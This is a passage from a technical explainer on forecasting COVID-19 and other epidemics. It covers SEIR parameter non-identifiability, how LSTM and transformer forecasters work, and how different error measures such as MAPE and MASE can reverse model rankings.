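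$$\left(1+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right)=\mathcal{R}$$

With a latent period of 4.5 days and an infectious period of 6 days, this becomes $(1+4.5r)(1+6r)=\mathcal{R}$. Starting from 1,000 confirmed cases a day, the forecasts are:

| $\mathcal{R}$ | Daily growth rate $r$ | Cases after 7 days | Cases after 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.020 | 869 | 570 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
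| 1.2 | 0.018 | 1,136 | 1,664 |
| 1.4 | 0.035 | 1,277 | 2,661 |

If a forecaster assumes 1.2 when the true value is 1.4, the forecast is 141 cases too low after a week and 997 too low after four weeks. If transmission changed only on the day of the forecast, the error after a week would be even smaller, because the latent period and the reporting delay postpone the effect.

Leaving out the depletion of susceptible people makes little difference here. At a reproduction number of 1.4, health authorities would confirm about 47,500 cases over the 28 days. With a reporting fraction of 0.4, these cases would represent about 119,000 infections, or 1.2% of a population of ten million. Over such a horizon, the forecast from an SEIR model with a constant transmission rate is nearly the same straight line on the log scale as that from an ARIMA model with two differences. Modelling depletion matters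 in longer forecasts, or when a large share of the population is catching the virus.

### Different parameters, the same past

A parameter is non-identifiable if the data cannot determine its value. In SEIR models this happens easily, because early counts mostly reveal the growth rate, and many combinations of parameters produce the same one. Suppose confirmed cases are growing at $r=0.10$ a day. All three models below fit that growth exactly:

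| Latent period | Infectious period | $\mathcal{R}$ | Share infected before infections decline | Change in daily cases over 28 days if transmission halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 1.69 | 41% | × 0.47 |
| 4.5 days | 6 days | 2.32 | 57% | × 1.51 |
| 5 days | 10 days | 3.00 | 67% | × 2.33 |

The fourth column assumes that everyone was susceptible at the start and that transmission stays constant. The last column assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. The models agree about the past, but after the same intervention one forecasts that cases will halve and another that they will more than double.

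Sauer, Berry and colleagues, in *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, tried to recover the three SEIR rates of simulated epidemics from 1,000 different starting guesses. Using noise-free data from days 50 to 100, which included the peak, they found the right values to within 0.1% in over 95% of attempts. From days 0 to 50 alone, they could not recover the rates at all. Before the peak, a forecaster has to know two of the three rates from other evidence to estimate the third.

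More testing before an epidemic peaks does little to improve estimates of the transmission rate or the reproduction number. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) studied a simpler model without the exposed group. Increasing the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 told them little more about either quantity, though they could estimate the growth rate early.

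Some ambiguities in a model's parameters do not harm its forecasts. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, proved that swapping the rates $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, with matching changes to the starting numbers, leaves the infectious curve unchanged. In their simulated example, about 80% of a million starting guesses led to the swapped values. Using the swapped values does not affect a forecast of counts as long as the rates stay constant, but it gives a wrong estimate of how long people remain infectious.

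Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen show that an unknown reporting fraction can also make the transmission rate impossible to determine, although perfect data would still reveal the current reproduction number. When transmission varies freely, even the reproduction number may be impossible to determine. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) constructs two epidemics with identical daily confirmed cases but quite different reproduction numbers.

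Forecasts become unreliable when parameter sets that fit the past almost equally well lead to different futures. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model with a group for people in confinement to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into lockdown. Under the plausible parameter values, active cases could either flatten or keep growing exponentially, and only 26% of those values led to a peak. Spain tightened its lockdown the next day and active cases peaked around 18 April, so the outcome cannot show whether 26% was right for the original measures. The uncertainty persisted when they fitted the model to flawless simulated data from the growth phase, so bad data were not its only cause.

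Adding compartments can make forecasts less reliable, because different parameter values may fit the same data equally well. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2020) fitted a nine-compartment model to Italian figures for home isolation, hospital treatment, recoveries and deaths. Two sets of parameters fitted equally well. In one, 12% of newly infected people had no symptoms and the number of undetected asymptomatic carriers stayed near zero. In the other, 45% of newly infected people had no symptoms and the number of undetected asymptomatic carriers peaked at 25,343.

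SEIR-HCD has a similar weakness if the forecaster fits it only to cases and deaths. Suppose 10% of infected people go to hospital, 40% of hospital patients become critical and half of critical patients die. The risk of death per infection is then 2.5%. It is also 2.5% if 20% of infected people go to hospital, 20% of hospital patients become critical and 57% of critical patients die, but this gives twice as many first admissions.

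Non-identifiability may explain much of the early disagreement between forecasts. Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, call it the main reason predictions for Wuhan varied so widely. They also found, using the Akaike information criterion, that a model without the exposed group fit the confirmed cases much better than SEIR did. That result concerns fit to past data, so it does not show which model forecasts better.

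### Comparing policies

Compartmental models can also compare policies, and forecasting next week's count is often not their main use. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models* describes them as a way to evaluate interventions that would be impractical or unethical to test. The modeller runs the same epidemic twice and changes only the policy. In the state with 1,000 cases a day and a reproduction number of 1.4, a measure that cuts transmission by a quarter lowers the reproduction number to 1.05. After 28 days, the state then has about 1,140 daily cases instead of 2,661. An ARIMA model that uses only past counts has no transmission rate that the modeller could change to represent the policy.

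Comparing two runs of a compartmental model can be useful even if the model forecasts next week's counts badly. If the model leaves out weekday patterns, or starts both runs 20% too low, its daily errors may be large, but the ratio between the two outcomes stays the same. A projection of what will happen under current policy may also be wrong because a government changes the policy in response to it.

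However, the comparison depends on the parameters that are hard to estimate from case counts. As Case and colleagues point out, models that predict the same early course for an outbreak can predict different effects from the same intervention. Modellers therefore need outside evidence, such as clinical studies of how long people stay infectious or antibody surveys of how many have caught the virus. Short-term accuracy cannot replace this evidence. If transmission stayed constant, the three models growing at 0.10 a day would have nearly the same error at seven days, yet halving transmission would stop the epidemic in only some of them.

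## How LSTM and transformer forecasters work

A neural network predicts future counts from past ones, as an ARIMA-type model does, without using a transmission rate or a count of susceptible people. Unlike an ARIMA-type model, it can represent nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones, but the forecaster has to estimate far more parameters from the same short series.

### From a series to training examples

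The forecaster first cuts the series into sliding windows, each pairing a fixed number of past days (the input) with the days that follow them (the target). With 14 days of input and 7 of target, the first example pairs days 1–14 with days 15–21, and the second days 2–15 with days 16–22. A series of $T$ days yields $T-w-H+1$ examples, where $w$ is the input length and $H$ the longest horizon, so 200 days yield 180. Neighbouring examples share 13 of their 14 input days, so the 180 examples contain much less information than 180 separate outbreaks would.

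A longer input window gives the model more history but leaves fewer training examples. *A Comparative Study on Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Forecast* compared LSTM windows of 60 to 140 days, with 240 days of training data, and found that 100 days was the most accurate. *A Hybrid Model for Coronavirus Disease 2019 Forecasting* compared windows of 5 to 17 days for California and found that seven days was best. It attributes this to the incubation period, but the weekly reporting cycle would explain it equally well. Both studies compared the windows on the test period, so neither shows that a forecaster could have picked the best length beforehand.

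Networks train poorly on raw inputs that run from 0 to 62,168, as California's daily cases do. Min-max scaling squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1:

$$x'_t=\frac{x_t-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

California's median of 3,529 cases then becomes 0.057. The minimum and maximum should come from the training data alone, as in *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever*, because a maximum from the test period gives the model information about the height of a future wave. Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2021), in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, divided by the maximum of the whole series, including the test period. This probably did no harm for India as a whole, since the peak came around 7 May 2021, before their main training period ended on 15 May.

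### Training the weights

A network's weights, its adjustable values, start as small random numbers. The network makes forecasts for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures their error. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. With 180 examples in batches of 32, each epoch has six updates, so 500 epochs have 3,000.

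The choice of loss affects the forecast. Zhao and colleagues trained their transformer to minimise the mean absolute error, while Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, trained an LSTM to minimise the squared error. Minimising squared error moves a forecast towards the mean of the possible outcomes, and minimising absolute error moves it towards the median. If a state reports no deaths on nine days out of ten and 20 on the tenth, with no pattern to the timing, the best forecast is 2 under squared error and 0 under absolute error.

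With enough epochs, a network can overfit, which means it memorises its training examples, including any backlogs, and then forecasts new days badly. In *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (2025), which covers influenza A, an LSTM's mean squared error was 0.0039 on the training data and 0.0545 on the test data, about 14 times as high. Some of that gap may come from differences between the training and test periods.

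Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random share of the network's units at each update. Early stopping also reduces it, by ending training once the error on held-back data stops falling. Jin, Wang and Yan (2020), in *Inter-Series Attention Model for COVID-19 Forecasting*, held back the last seven days before each forecast origin. The drawback is that the newest outcomes, which best reflect current conditions, do not help to set the weights.

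### Forecasting several days ahead

A recursive forecaster feeds each day's prediction back in as input for the next day, as an ARIMA-type model does, so small errors can compound. If each step overstates growth by 1%, the forecast is 7% too high after a week and 32% too high after four weeks. The network was also trained on real counts, with their noise and weekday dips, but when forecasting it takes its own smoother predictions as input.

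A direct forecaster predicts every day of the horizon from the real data alone, without using its own predictions as inputs. The LSTM in *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations* outputs all 14 days at once. Direct forecasting needs more weights in the output layer, and a longer horizon leaves fewer training examples. Extending it from 7 to 28 days, for example, reduces the number of examples from 180 to 159.

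Additional inputs complicate the recursive method, because the forecaster would need their future values too. In *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting*, Wang, Adiga and colleagues (2020) therefore forecast recursively when case counts were the only input, and trained a separate network for each week ahead when they added testing data and other series. Chandra and colleagues combined the two methods. Their networks took six past values and forecast the next four days directly, and the team fed these forecasts back in to reach 60 days.

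### One step of an LSTM

After each day of the window, an LSTM passes on two sets of numbers: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is its output for that day. Three gates control the memory:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=s(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f)\\
i_t&=s(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i)\\
o_t&=s(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o)\\
\tilde c_t&=\tanh(W_cx_t+U_ch_{t-1}+b_c)\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t\\
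h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the scaled count, the $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

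Suppose one unit has a memory of 0.40, and today's count produces gate values of $f=0.9$, $i=0.5$ and $o=0.8$ and a candidate value of 0.6. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(0.66) = 0.46. After the last day of the window, an output layer takes a weighted sum of all the units' hidden states, and the forecaster reverses the scaling to convert the result into a number of cases.

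An LSTM's forget gate controls how long a daily count stays in the network's memory. If the gate stays at 0.9, 48% of a day's contribution remains after a week; at 0.5, less than 1% remains. Because the gate values depend on the data, the network can keep past counts in memory during a steady decline and discard them when cases jump. An ARIMA-type model applies the same coefficients in both situations.

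That flexibility takes many weights. For a layer of 32 units with one input, each of the four lines that contain weights has 32 for the input, 32 × 32 for the previous hidden state and 32 biases:

$$4\times(32\times1+32\times32+32)=4{,}352$$

An LSTM layer with 32 units and one input series has 4,352 weights, counting biases, and the output layer adds 33 more for a one-day forecast. A single region might have 200 daily observations, about one for every 22 weights, whereas the largest SARIMA model in Zhao and colleagues' grid has 17 parameters. Chandra and colleagues' LSTM for a single series had two such layers, with 12,672 weights before the output layer. Dropout and early stopping constrain the weights, so a network is less flexible than these counts suggest, but the counts show why the link between sample size and error matters so much for neural networks.

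### Attention

In an LSTM, information from the first day of a window has to pass through every later step. A transformer instead compares all the days directly. It multiplies each day's data by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, then combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores $e_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

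$$a_j=\frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k)}$$

The result is an average of the values, weighted by similarity. For example, if a state's current week has similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three past weeks, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If cases rose by 20%, rose by 5% and fell by 10% after those weeks, respectively, the weighted average is a rise of 13.6%. A real transformer averages learned vectors instead of percentages and usually passes them through several layers.

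The attention formula ignores the order of the days, so transformers add a code for each day's position. *Forecasting COVID-19 New Cases Using Transformer Deep Learning Model* (Patil, Mollaei and Barati Farimani, 2023) uses a design called Informer to forecast four days of cases from the previous ten. Informer saves computation by calculating attention for only the most informative queries. This helps with inputs of thousands of steps but saves little here, because ten days require only 100 comparisons.

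The size of Patil and colleagues' network is a greater concern, because they trained it on 292 days of data from each of three countries. The network represents each day by 512 numbers, and one standard attention layer of that width has over a million weights.

### ACTS, a transformer that compares regions

Jin and colleagues designed their transformer-based model, Attention Crossing Time Series (ACTS), to work despite this shortage of data. They had noticed that confirmed cases in Santa Barbara County, California, grew in mid-June 2020 much as Mexico's had 11 days earlier, though on a different scale. ACTS searches for such matches automatically. Zhao and colleagues later chose it as the deep learning model for their comparison.

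ACTS first removes the trend with Holt smoothing, which tracks a level $a_t$ and a slope $b_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_t&=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha)(a_{t-1}+b_{t-1})\\
b_t&=\beta(a_t-a_{t-1})+(1-\beta)b_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

The trend forecast for $h$ days ahead is $a_t+hb_t$, and the residual is $x_t-a_t$. Suppose yesterday's level was 950 with a slope of 20, today's count is 1,000, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$. The level becomes 985, the slope 23 and the residual 15, and the seven-day trend forecast is 985 + 7 × 23 = 1,146. This smoothing method is equivalent to ARIMA(0,2,2), so ACTS contains an ARIMA-type model. Training fits each region's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and starting values together with the network's weights.

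Next, ACTS cuts the residuals into segments of 7 or 14 days. It takes running sums within each segment and rescales them to start at 0 and end at 1, so that a small state's pattern can match a large one's. The rescaling divides by the sum of the residuals after the segment's first day. Because residuals can be positive or negative, that sum can be close to zero and inflate the rescaled values.

A convolution then applies the same small set of weights along the segment to encode it as a vector of 16 or 32 numbers. A second convolution encodes the days after the segment.

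The latest segment of the target region, $i_0$, supplies the query $q$. Every earlier segment from every region supplies a key $k$, and its aftermath supplies a value $v$. The attention step is

$$\hat v=\sum_{i,t}\frac{\exp(\langle q^{i_0}_T,k^i_t\rangle)}{\sum_{j,u}\exp(\langle q^{i_0}_T,k^j_u\rangle)}\,v^i_t$$

where $\langle q,k\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. ACTS converts the averaged aftermath back into a forecast of the residuals and adds the trend forecast. With 200 days of data, 14-day segments and a seven-day horizon, one region offers 180 past segments. The 50 states and the District of Columbia, which Jin and colleagues used, offer 9,180.

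Jin and colleagues removed parts of ACTS one at a time to measure what each contributed, using data up to 30 August 2020. Accuracy fell most when they restricted attention to the target region's own past, and less when they removed the trend step. ACTS also forecast new cases more accurately than two transformers without attention across regions, at all six forecast dates from June to August 2020. The removal test is better evidence that attention across regions helps, because the two transformers also differ from ACTS in other ways, but the test covers only one forecast date.

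ACTS trains quickly. Zhao and colleagues report 0.26 seconds per epoch, so their longest setting of 1,800 epochs takes about eight minutes.

### Pooling regions

A forecaster can also train an ordinary LSTM on many regions at once. Lucas and colleagues trained on weekly figures from counties across the 48 contiguous US states. Each network had two LSTM layers of 64 units, ten input series and about 54,000 weights. For their first forecasts, at the end of October 2020, each county had about 20 ten-week windows that could serve as training examples for a one-week forecast. Roughly 3,100 counties provided about 62,000 examples in total, before the team dropped windows that contained a week with no reported cases.

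Pooling regions increases the number of examples more than the amount of information, because neighbouring counties go through the same wave in the same weeks, under similar rules and with the same variant. The regions also need a common scale. ACTS measures its training loss in cases, so a 10% error counts as about 353 cases at California's median and 7 at Hawaii's, and the large states mostly determine the shared weights.

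Results on pooling are mixed. Wang, Adiga and colleagues had only 11 weeks of data for their first forecast in May 2020, or eight examples per county with their three-week windows. They trained simple recurrent networks, which preceded the LSTM and lack its gates, either on one county or on a group of counties from the same state or with similar curves. On average, the grouped networks had a root mean squared error of 72 cases one week ahead and 117 four weeks ahead, against 65 and 109 for the single-county networks, and their percentage errors were also higher.

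However, networks trained on counties with similar curves gave the best forecast in more counties than networks trained on a single county. The study included three versions trained on similar counties and only one trained on single counties, so the similar-county networks had more chances to come out best. Pretraining networks on unrelated series pools data even more broadly.

### Adding mobility, policy and vaccination data

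A network can take additional time series as inputs without a theory of how they affect transmission. Each added series requires only 128 more weights in a 32-unit LSTM layer. Patil and colleagues added an index of the strictness of government measures and scores for mask and stay-at-home rules. For a forecast of 2–5 January 2022, they assumed the rules would stay unchanged.

*A Mobility-Aware Deep Learning Model for Long-Term COVID-19 Pandemic Prediction* (2022) also forecasts mobility, using past mobility, cumulative cases and the day of the week. This removes the need to assume constant mobility, but any error in the mobility forecast carries over to the case forecast.

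Inputs can also describe a region's links with other places. Lucas and colleagues averaged the case rates of other counties, weighting each by how likely its Facebook users were to be friends with users in the target county. If 80% of the weight falls on a county with 10 cases per 10,000 people and 20% on one with 50, the input is 18 per 10,000. A rise in cases in a closely connected county can then raise the forecast before local cases increase.

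More inputs do not reliably improve accuracy. Chandra and colleagues tested LSTMs on the period from 16 May to 27 September 2021. Adding the counts of individual states cut the root mean squared error for India as a whole from 35,540 to 13,325 cases a day, but adding neighbouring states' counts raised the error for Delhi from 266 to 1,693. For US states, Wang, Adiga and colleagues found that adding deaths, growth rates and testing data lowered the root mean squared error by 11–15% but raised the average percentage error. The improvement probably came mostly from states with many cases, which dominate the root mean squared error.

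Vaccination data are hard to use because the share of people vaccinated was zero throughout most of 2020. An input that is always zero has no effect on the loss, so training leaves its weights at their random starting values unless the method shrinks unused weights. When vaccination begins, the new input changes the forecast arbitrarily until the network has trained on enough later data. *A Mobility-Aware Deep Learning Model for Long-Term COVID-19 Pandemic Prediction* leaves vaccination out and ends its data in March 2021, partly because the omission would bias later forecasts.

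### Where the networks break

Scaling can fail when a new wave exceeds the old ones. According to Chandra and colleagues, India's first wave peaked at 97,894 daily cases in September 2020 and its second at 401,078 in May 2021. If the first peak is scaled to 1, the second becomes 4.1. The LSTM's gates and tanh functions flatten out at such large inputs. With an input weight of 2, tanh turns scaled counts of 0.25 and 1 into 0.46 and 0.96, but counts of 1 and 4.1 into 0.96 and 1.00, so the network can barely distinguish the old peak from one four times as high. Taking logarithms before scaling greatly reduces the problem, because the logarithm of the second peak is only 12% above that of the first.

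An LSTM with a linear output layer also has a fixed ceiling. Every hidden state $h_k$ lies between −1 and 1, so with output weights $w_k$ and bias $b$, the scaled forecast satisfies

$$\hat y=b+\sum_k w_kh_k< b+\sum_k|w_k|$$

whatever the input. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this limit for LSTMs that forecast Swiss river flow. It averaged 73 mm a day, although the training data contained a flow of 183 mm. The highest forecast was only 60 mm, even when the researchers fed in 1,000 mm of rain a day, partly because the gates blocked the extreme inputs. The inequality applies equally to case counts, but the height of the ceiling depends on the training. If the network forecasts growth rates instead of counts, the ceiling limits growth and the counts can still pass any earlier peak.

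Attention has a similar limit because the softmax weights are positive and add up to 1. ACTS can therefore only blend what followed past segments, and growth of a new kind has to come from its trend forecast. The trend forecast is a straight line, so it can miss a change in direction. Jin and colleagues' forecast of daily hospital admissions in Maryland, made on 30 August 2020, was consistently too low because ACTS extended an earlier decline.

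A network can also learn a pattern that later stops holding. In spring 2020, lockdowns followed steep growth in many places. A network trained only on counts from those months may learn that steep growth soon ends, and then forecast a downturn in a later wave when no lockdown is coming.

Finally, training the same network twice on the same data can give different forecasts because the weights start at random values. Chandra and colleagues trained each network 30 times. For India, with the states' counts as inputs, a standard LSTM had an average error of 13,325 cases, with a standard deviation of 2,145 between runs. An encoder-decoder LSTM, which uses one network to summarise the input and another to produce the forecast, averaged 15,250 with a standard deviation of 6,356. If each had been trained only once, either could easily have had the lower error.

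The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other types of model. For hospital admissions forecast on 2 August 2020, ACTS ranked first with a total error equal to 66% of actual admissions, just ahead of a compartmental model at 67%. But the ACTS figure varied by about 9 percentage points either way over five random starts.

Lucas and colleagues reduced this variation by training ten networks and taking the median of their forecasts. The median is less affected by one network's unlucky starting weights, but it keeps any error the networks share from training on the same past waves.

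## How forecast error is measured

To rank two forecasters, researchers condense each one's daily errors into a single number, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking. Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases on each of five days, 100 on the sixth, when most laboratories close, and 1,900 on the seventh, when the backlog comes in. Forecast A is 1,000 every day, which is the true average, and Forecast B is 500 every day.

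Forecast A is exactly right on five days and wrong by 900 on the other two. Forecast B is wrong by 500 on five days, by 400 on one and by 1,400 on another. B scores better than A on one of the most common error measures, though few people would choose it.

### Seven formulas

In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the true count, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of days in the test. The two simplest measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

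$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

A's MAE is 1,800 / 7 = 257 cases a day, and B's is 4,300 / 7 = 614. In the MAE, one error of 900 counts as much as nine errors of 100. The RMSE squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for more. A's RMSE is 481, nearly twice its MAE, because all of its error falls on two days. If the same total were spread evenly over the week, both measures would be 257.

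The RMSE is sensitive to reporting corrections. Suppose a model forecasts one death a day for a week, and the reported counts are one death on each of the first six days and then Hawaii's correction of 59 on the seventh. The MAE is 8.3 and the RMSE is 21.9. Both measures can be calculated when counts are zero, but a constant forecast of zero gets a low MAE if most days have no deaths.

Three other measures express the error as a percentage. They are the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) and the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE):

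$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t},\qquad \text{WAPE}=100\,\frac{\sum_t|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sum_t y_t},\qquad \text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{2|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t+\hat y_t}$$

MAPE divides each day's error by that day's count before averaging. WAPE adds up the errors and divides the sum by the total count. sMAPE is symmetric in that swapping the forecast and the true count does not change it, but *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that it penalises low forecasts more than high ones. If the true count is 100, a forecast of 50 gives an sMAPE of 67% and a forecast of 150 gives 40%.

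The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) compares ratios, and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the MAE with the typical daily change in the training data, which has $T$ days:

$$\text{RMSLE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\ln(\hat y_t+1)-\ln(y_t+1)\right]^2},\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

For large counts, forecasting half the true number gives about the same RMSLE as forecasting double, but the MAPE is 50% for the first and 100% for the second.

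Calculating the MASE requires earlier counts, so this example assumes that every earlier week followed the same pattern as this one. The count then changed by 900, 1,800 and 900 around each weekend and stayed level otherwise, so the average absolute change was 514 a day. The last column of the table gives the constant forecast that would have scored best on each measure.

| Measure | Forecast A (1,000) | Forecast B (500) | Best constant forecast |
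|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 257 | 614 | 1,000 |
| RMSE | 481 | 694 | 1,000 |
| MAPE | 135% | 103% | 100 |
| WAPE | 25.7% | 61.4% | 1,000 |
| sMAPE | 32% | 83% | 1,000 |
| RMSLE | 0.90 | 0.98 | about 790 |
| MASE | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1,000 |

WAPE and MAE must agree here. Dividing the top and bottom of the WAPE formula by $n$ gives

$$\text{WAPE}=100\times\frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar y}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean true count. Every model tested on the same days of the same series has the same $\bar y$, so the two measures always rank the models identically. In Zhao and colleagues' one-week case forecasts, for example, choosing a better model improved both the MAE and the WAPE by an average of 29.07%. Reporting both makes the error easier to interpret but adds no evidence about which model is better.

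### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, because the lowest sensible forecast is zero, but there is no limit on the error of a forecast that is too high. On the sixth day, A predicted 1,000 cases when the true count was 100, an error of 900%, which outweighs its five perfect days. Forecasting zero cases all week would give a MAPE of 100%, better than either A or B, so a published MAPE of exactly 100% may come from a model that forecast only zeros.

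MAPE gives more weight to days with fewer cases. An error of one case is a 1% error on the day with 100 cases, 0.1% on a day with 1,000 and about 0.05% on the day with 1,900. The quietest day carries 64% of the total weight, so the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 100 cases, a tenth of the true average. WAPE weights each day's percentage error by that day's cases, so the quiet day's 900% error has a weight of only 1.4%.

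*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a general rule for minimising the expected percentage error of a forecast. The forecaster divides the probability of each possible count $y$ by $y$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and reports the median of this new distribution. Dividing by $y$ gives low counts more weight than they have in the ordinary median, which minimises the expected absolute error.

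Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price shows how extreme the effect can be. A statistician who knew the process generating the price predicted its true mean each day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician's average percentage error was about 18 times the pessimist's. The pessimist also had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician predicted means rather than medians. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician who predicted medians had an absolute error of 0.86.

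In comparisons of COVID-19 models, too, the error measure used for scoring can differ from the loss used for training. In Zhao and colleagues' study, MAE is closer to the loss they used to train their transformer, ACTS, and RMSLE is closer to the one they used to fit their compartmental model, SEIR-HCD. This mismatch may not matter much in large tests. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites experiments in which training on one measure and scoring on another barely changed the final accuracy.

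Zhao and colleagues' main measure, which they call Accuracy, has much the same bias as MAPE:

$$\text{Accuracy}=1-\sqrt{\frac{r_1^2+\dots+r_n^2}{n}},\qquad r_t=\frac{\hat y_t-y_t}{1+y_t}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, forecast A scores −2.37, forecast B scores −0.58 and a forecast of zero cases scores about 0. The forecast of zero cases therefore ranks first, although it is the worst of the three.

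Smoothing the counts before scoring removes the reversal. If every week repeats the pattern, the seven-day average is always 1,000, so A's MAPE is 0% and B's is 50%. The same forecasts can therefore have very different MAPEs on averaged and raw counts.

### Counts near zero

MAPE is undefined on any day with a true count of zero, which rules it out for at least half of Hawaii's daily death counts. Some software skips those days, so deaths wrongly forecast for them don't affect the score. Other software seems to replace the zero with a tiny number. That would explain the results in *A novel bidirectional LSTM deep learning approach for COVID-19 forecasting*, where one model's MAPE was at least 4.47 × 10¹⁵ in a quarter of countries and reached 1.81 × 10¹⁹, although its median MAE was an unremarkable 157 cases a day.

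The sMAPE avoids infinite values, but when the true count is zero, it equals 200% for every positive forecast, whether the forecast is 1 death or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the formula gives 0/0. WAPE is undefined only if every day in the test has a count of zero, but over a short test with few deaths, its denominator can be so small that one or two deaths determine the score.

Adding 1 to each count before taking logarithms keeps the RMSLE finite when counts are zero, but errors on small counts still have a large effect on the score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) give a rule of thumb in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the added constant makes little difference once counts exceed five times its size.

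The MASE becomes unstable when the training counts barely change, because its denominator is then close to zero. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the MASE over 16 Canadian series of daily COVID-19 cases. In the one-week test, an LSTM scored 7.3 and N-BEATS, another neural network, scored 1,112. N-BEATS had the lower RMSE, however, at 174 cases against 415 for the LSTM. Its MASE was probably so high because a few regions had almost no cases in the training period. *EpiCastBench* omits the Canadian MASE for longer horizons because too many counts were zero.

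A model can also have a MASE above 1 and still beat the persistence baseline, because the denominator measures one-day changes while the forecast may reach much further ahead. If cases rise by 20 every day, a seven-day persistence forecast is wrong by 20 on the first day and by 140 on the seventh. Its average error is 80, so its MASE over the week is 4.

Dividing a model's MAE by the baseline's MAE on the same test days is a safer comparison. In the example, the last count before the test week is 1,900, so persistence has an MAE of 900. B's ratio is 614 / 900 = 0.68, so B beats persistence despite its MASE of 1.19. But a forecast that repeats the count from the same weekday a week earlier would have no error. On raw daily counts, a model can therefore beat ordinary persistence easily and still lose to a baseline with a weekly cycle.

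### Adding up regions

The largest region usually dominates an MAE calculated over several regions. Suppose daily cases are at their median in both California (3,529) and Hawaii (69). One model is wrong by 10% in California and 50% in Hawaii, a total of 353 + 35 = 388 cases. Another is wrong by 12% in California and exactly right in Hawaii, a total of 423 cases. The first model has the lower MAE, although the second is almost as accurate in California and much more accurate in Hawaii.

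The model with the lower MAE also has the lower WAPE if the researcher pools the errors and counts from both states before dividing. If the researcher instead calculates WAPE for each state and averages the two results, the first model scores 30% and the second 6%, which reverses the ranking. MAE and WAPE can therefore disagree when a study covers several regions. A paper needs to state whether it pooled the regions or averaged their scores so that readers can interpret its figures.

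Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, defend error measures that are dominated by large regions. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the percentage error is the same. That is reasonable for national planning, but a ranking determined mainly by errors in California is of little use to an official in Hawaii.

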